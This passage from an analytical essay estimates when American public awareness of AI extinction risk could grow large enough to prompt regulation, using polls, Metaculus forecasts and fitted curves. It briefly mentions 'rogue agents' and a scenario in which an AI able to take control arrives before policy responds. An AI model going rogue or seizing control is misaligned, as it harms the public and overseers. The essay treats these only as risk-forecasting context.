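The concern people express when asked may be enough to move a government. By September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and Quinnipiac University found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If that level of support is enough, A is zero, and rules would take effect at the end of 2027, 2029 or 2033, depending on the lag. A one-year response would then arrive at the early deadline, and a three-year response would come a year before the middle one.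 The answers in the rest of the table would stay the same.

The response time could also be counted from August 2023, when Pew first found a majority more concerned than excited about AI. A seven-year response would then finish in August 2030, four months before the middle deadline. A three-year response would have finished in August 2026, but there is still no federal law on frontier AI, so counted this way the federal response has already taken more than three years.

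A committed minority might matter more than a lukewarm majority. By August 2026, unprompted awareness had passed the 25% tipping point from Damon Centola's experiment, but how highly voters rank AI as an issue is a better measure of commitment. In the poll Jain described, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues in early June 2026. If that share grew at the same pace as the five-survey line, it would reach 25% in early 2030. Even a response that took only one year would then narrowly miss the middle deadline.

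The value of A depends far more on which measure of public opinion matters to politicians than on the slope of any one curve. It ranges from zero to more than three years, depending on the measure.

Forecasters expect salience to grow much faster than that. By mid-2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, estimated that 11.7% of Americans would call AI or technology the country's most important problem in January 2028 (*What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, 2025). Forecasters there noted that all technology issues together were still below 0.5%, while immigration was at 14% and inflation at 9%. At the pace of the five-survey line, going from 0.5% to 11.7% would take more than seven years, so these forecasters must expect a jump.

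But they have become less confident of one. In August 2025, the estimate for January 2028 was 19.3%. It then fell by more than a third over a year of rapid AI progress, which suggests that they had expected such progress to catch voters' attention sooner.

A government could regulate AI because of concerns about jobs and children, the strongest themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, long before half the public named AI as a cause of extinction. However, such rules might not reduce the largest risks.

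### Jumps, fades and ceilings

A smooth curve fits the five surveys reasonably well, but a series of jumps would too. The log-odds of awareness rose by 0.149 a month in the four months after ChatGPT's release, then by 0.026 a month until December 2025, and by 0.061 a month in 2026. The Observatory suggests that faster AI progress and the summer's rogue agents drove the latest rise. If 2027 is quieter and growth returns to 0.026 a month, awareness will reach 50% in September 2028.

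Awareness could also fall. American concern about extinction dropped ten points after 2023 before it recovered. If unprompted awareness slipped back to 24% by December 2027 and then grew at the quieter pace, it would reach 50% only in August 2031. That is after the middle deadline, so even an instant response would come too late.

The calculation changes most if awareness levels off below 50%. Replacing 1 − p with 0.4 − p in the log-odds and refitting the line sets a ceiling of 40%. The new curve gives 7.8%, 9.5%, 16.0%, 28.1% and 31.8% for the five surveys, a slightly worse fit but within each survey's margin of error. Awareness then reaches 37% in March 2028 and 39% in August 2029. The majority that was supposed to prompt a response never forms, so both the middle and late deadlines pass without one. Without the ceiling, a one-year response met the middle deadline with at least 21 months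 to spare.

The ceiling matters much less if politicians respond once a smaller share of the public is aware. With the 40% ceiling, awareness passes 35% in May 2027, only six months later than on the original curve. A response that takes a year would finish in May 2028, more than two and a half years before the middle deadline.

Five surveys are too few to tell whether there is such a ceiling. METR avoids fitting an S-curve to time horizons for a similar reason. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The next few surveys of awareness should help. For August 2027, the original curve predicts 43% and the curve with a ceiling predicts 36%. A survey of 300 people might not distinguish the two, because its margin of error is about 5.5 points, but a survey of 1,000 would reduce the margin to about 3.

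Politics could limit how far awareness spreads. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity has risen sharply among liberals since 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives. If unprompted awareness follows the same pattern, its growth will slow once most liberals who are open to the idea have accepted it, though this might not show in the national average for a while.

### When AI itself raises the alarm

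The calculation so far treats awareness and capability as separate, but people may become aware because AI improves. If that is the main cause, faster progress shortens A as well as D. It doesn't necessarily shorten L, because a parliament may not legislate any faster.

If awareness arrives in March 2028 and the response takes one year, the middle deadline leaves 21 months to spare. If AI advanced twice as fast, the wait for awareness would fall from about 16 months to eight, and the time until the deadline would fall from about four years to two. The response would still take a year, so the spare time would shrink to less than five months. Slower progress would delay awareness but delay the deadline by more, leaving more time to respond.

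The LessWrong essay *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter* argues hopefully that advances in AI capabilities will themselves raise public awareness of the risk. It expects companies to use AI agents for work slightly beyond their abilities, because an agent that makes mistakes can still be worth the money. Those mistakes would go viral, and people would start to see the agents as strange beings with goals of their own. The author guesses that the world will panic about AI "before it's entirely too late", but acknowledges that a system able to take control could arrive before public fear affects policy.

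One commenter objected that governments might restrict the most powerful models for national security. The public would then judge AI by clumsy products while far more dangerous systems stayed hidden. Some of this gap already exists without government secrecy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big companies use new models weeks before release and have early training data on future ones months in advance.

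Another commenter asked whether hostility would slow AI down. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the public already strongly opposes AI by August 2027, and the leading company has an approval rating of minus 40%. The essay's author replied that progress would take a little longer than in that scenario, giving people more time to see AI agents at work. The author's optimism therefore depends on a later deadline, as do most of the favourable results in the table.

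Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023) gives an earlier date for awareness than either of the lines above. In July 2025, the median forecast was April 2026, and the middle 50% ran from July 2025 to October 2027. On the five-survey line, only about 29% of Americans would have named AI unprompted in April 2026, but concern can be mainstream before half the population names AI unprompted.

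The survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* asked forecasters to predict both AI capabilities and public attention. In the matching Metaculus question, *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, the forecast was that 1.15% of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Repeating the survey every year would show whether public attention rises when AI does better than forecasters expected, which five surveys of awareness can't show.
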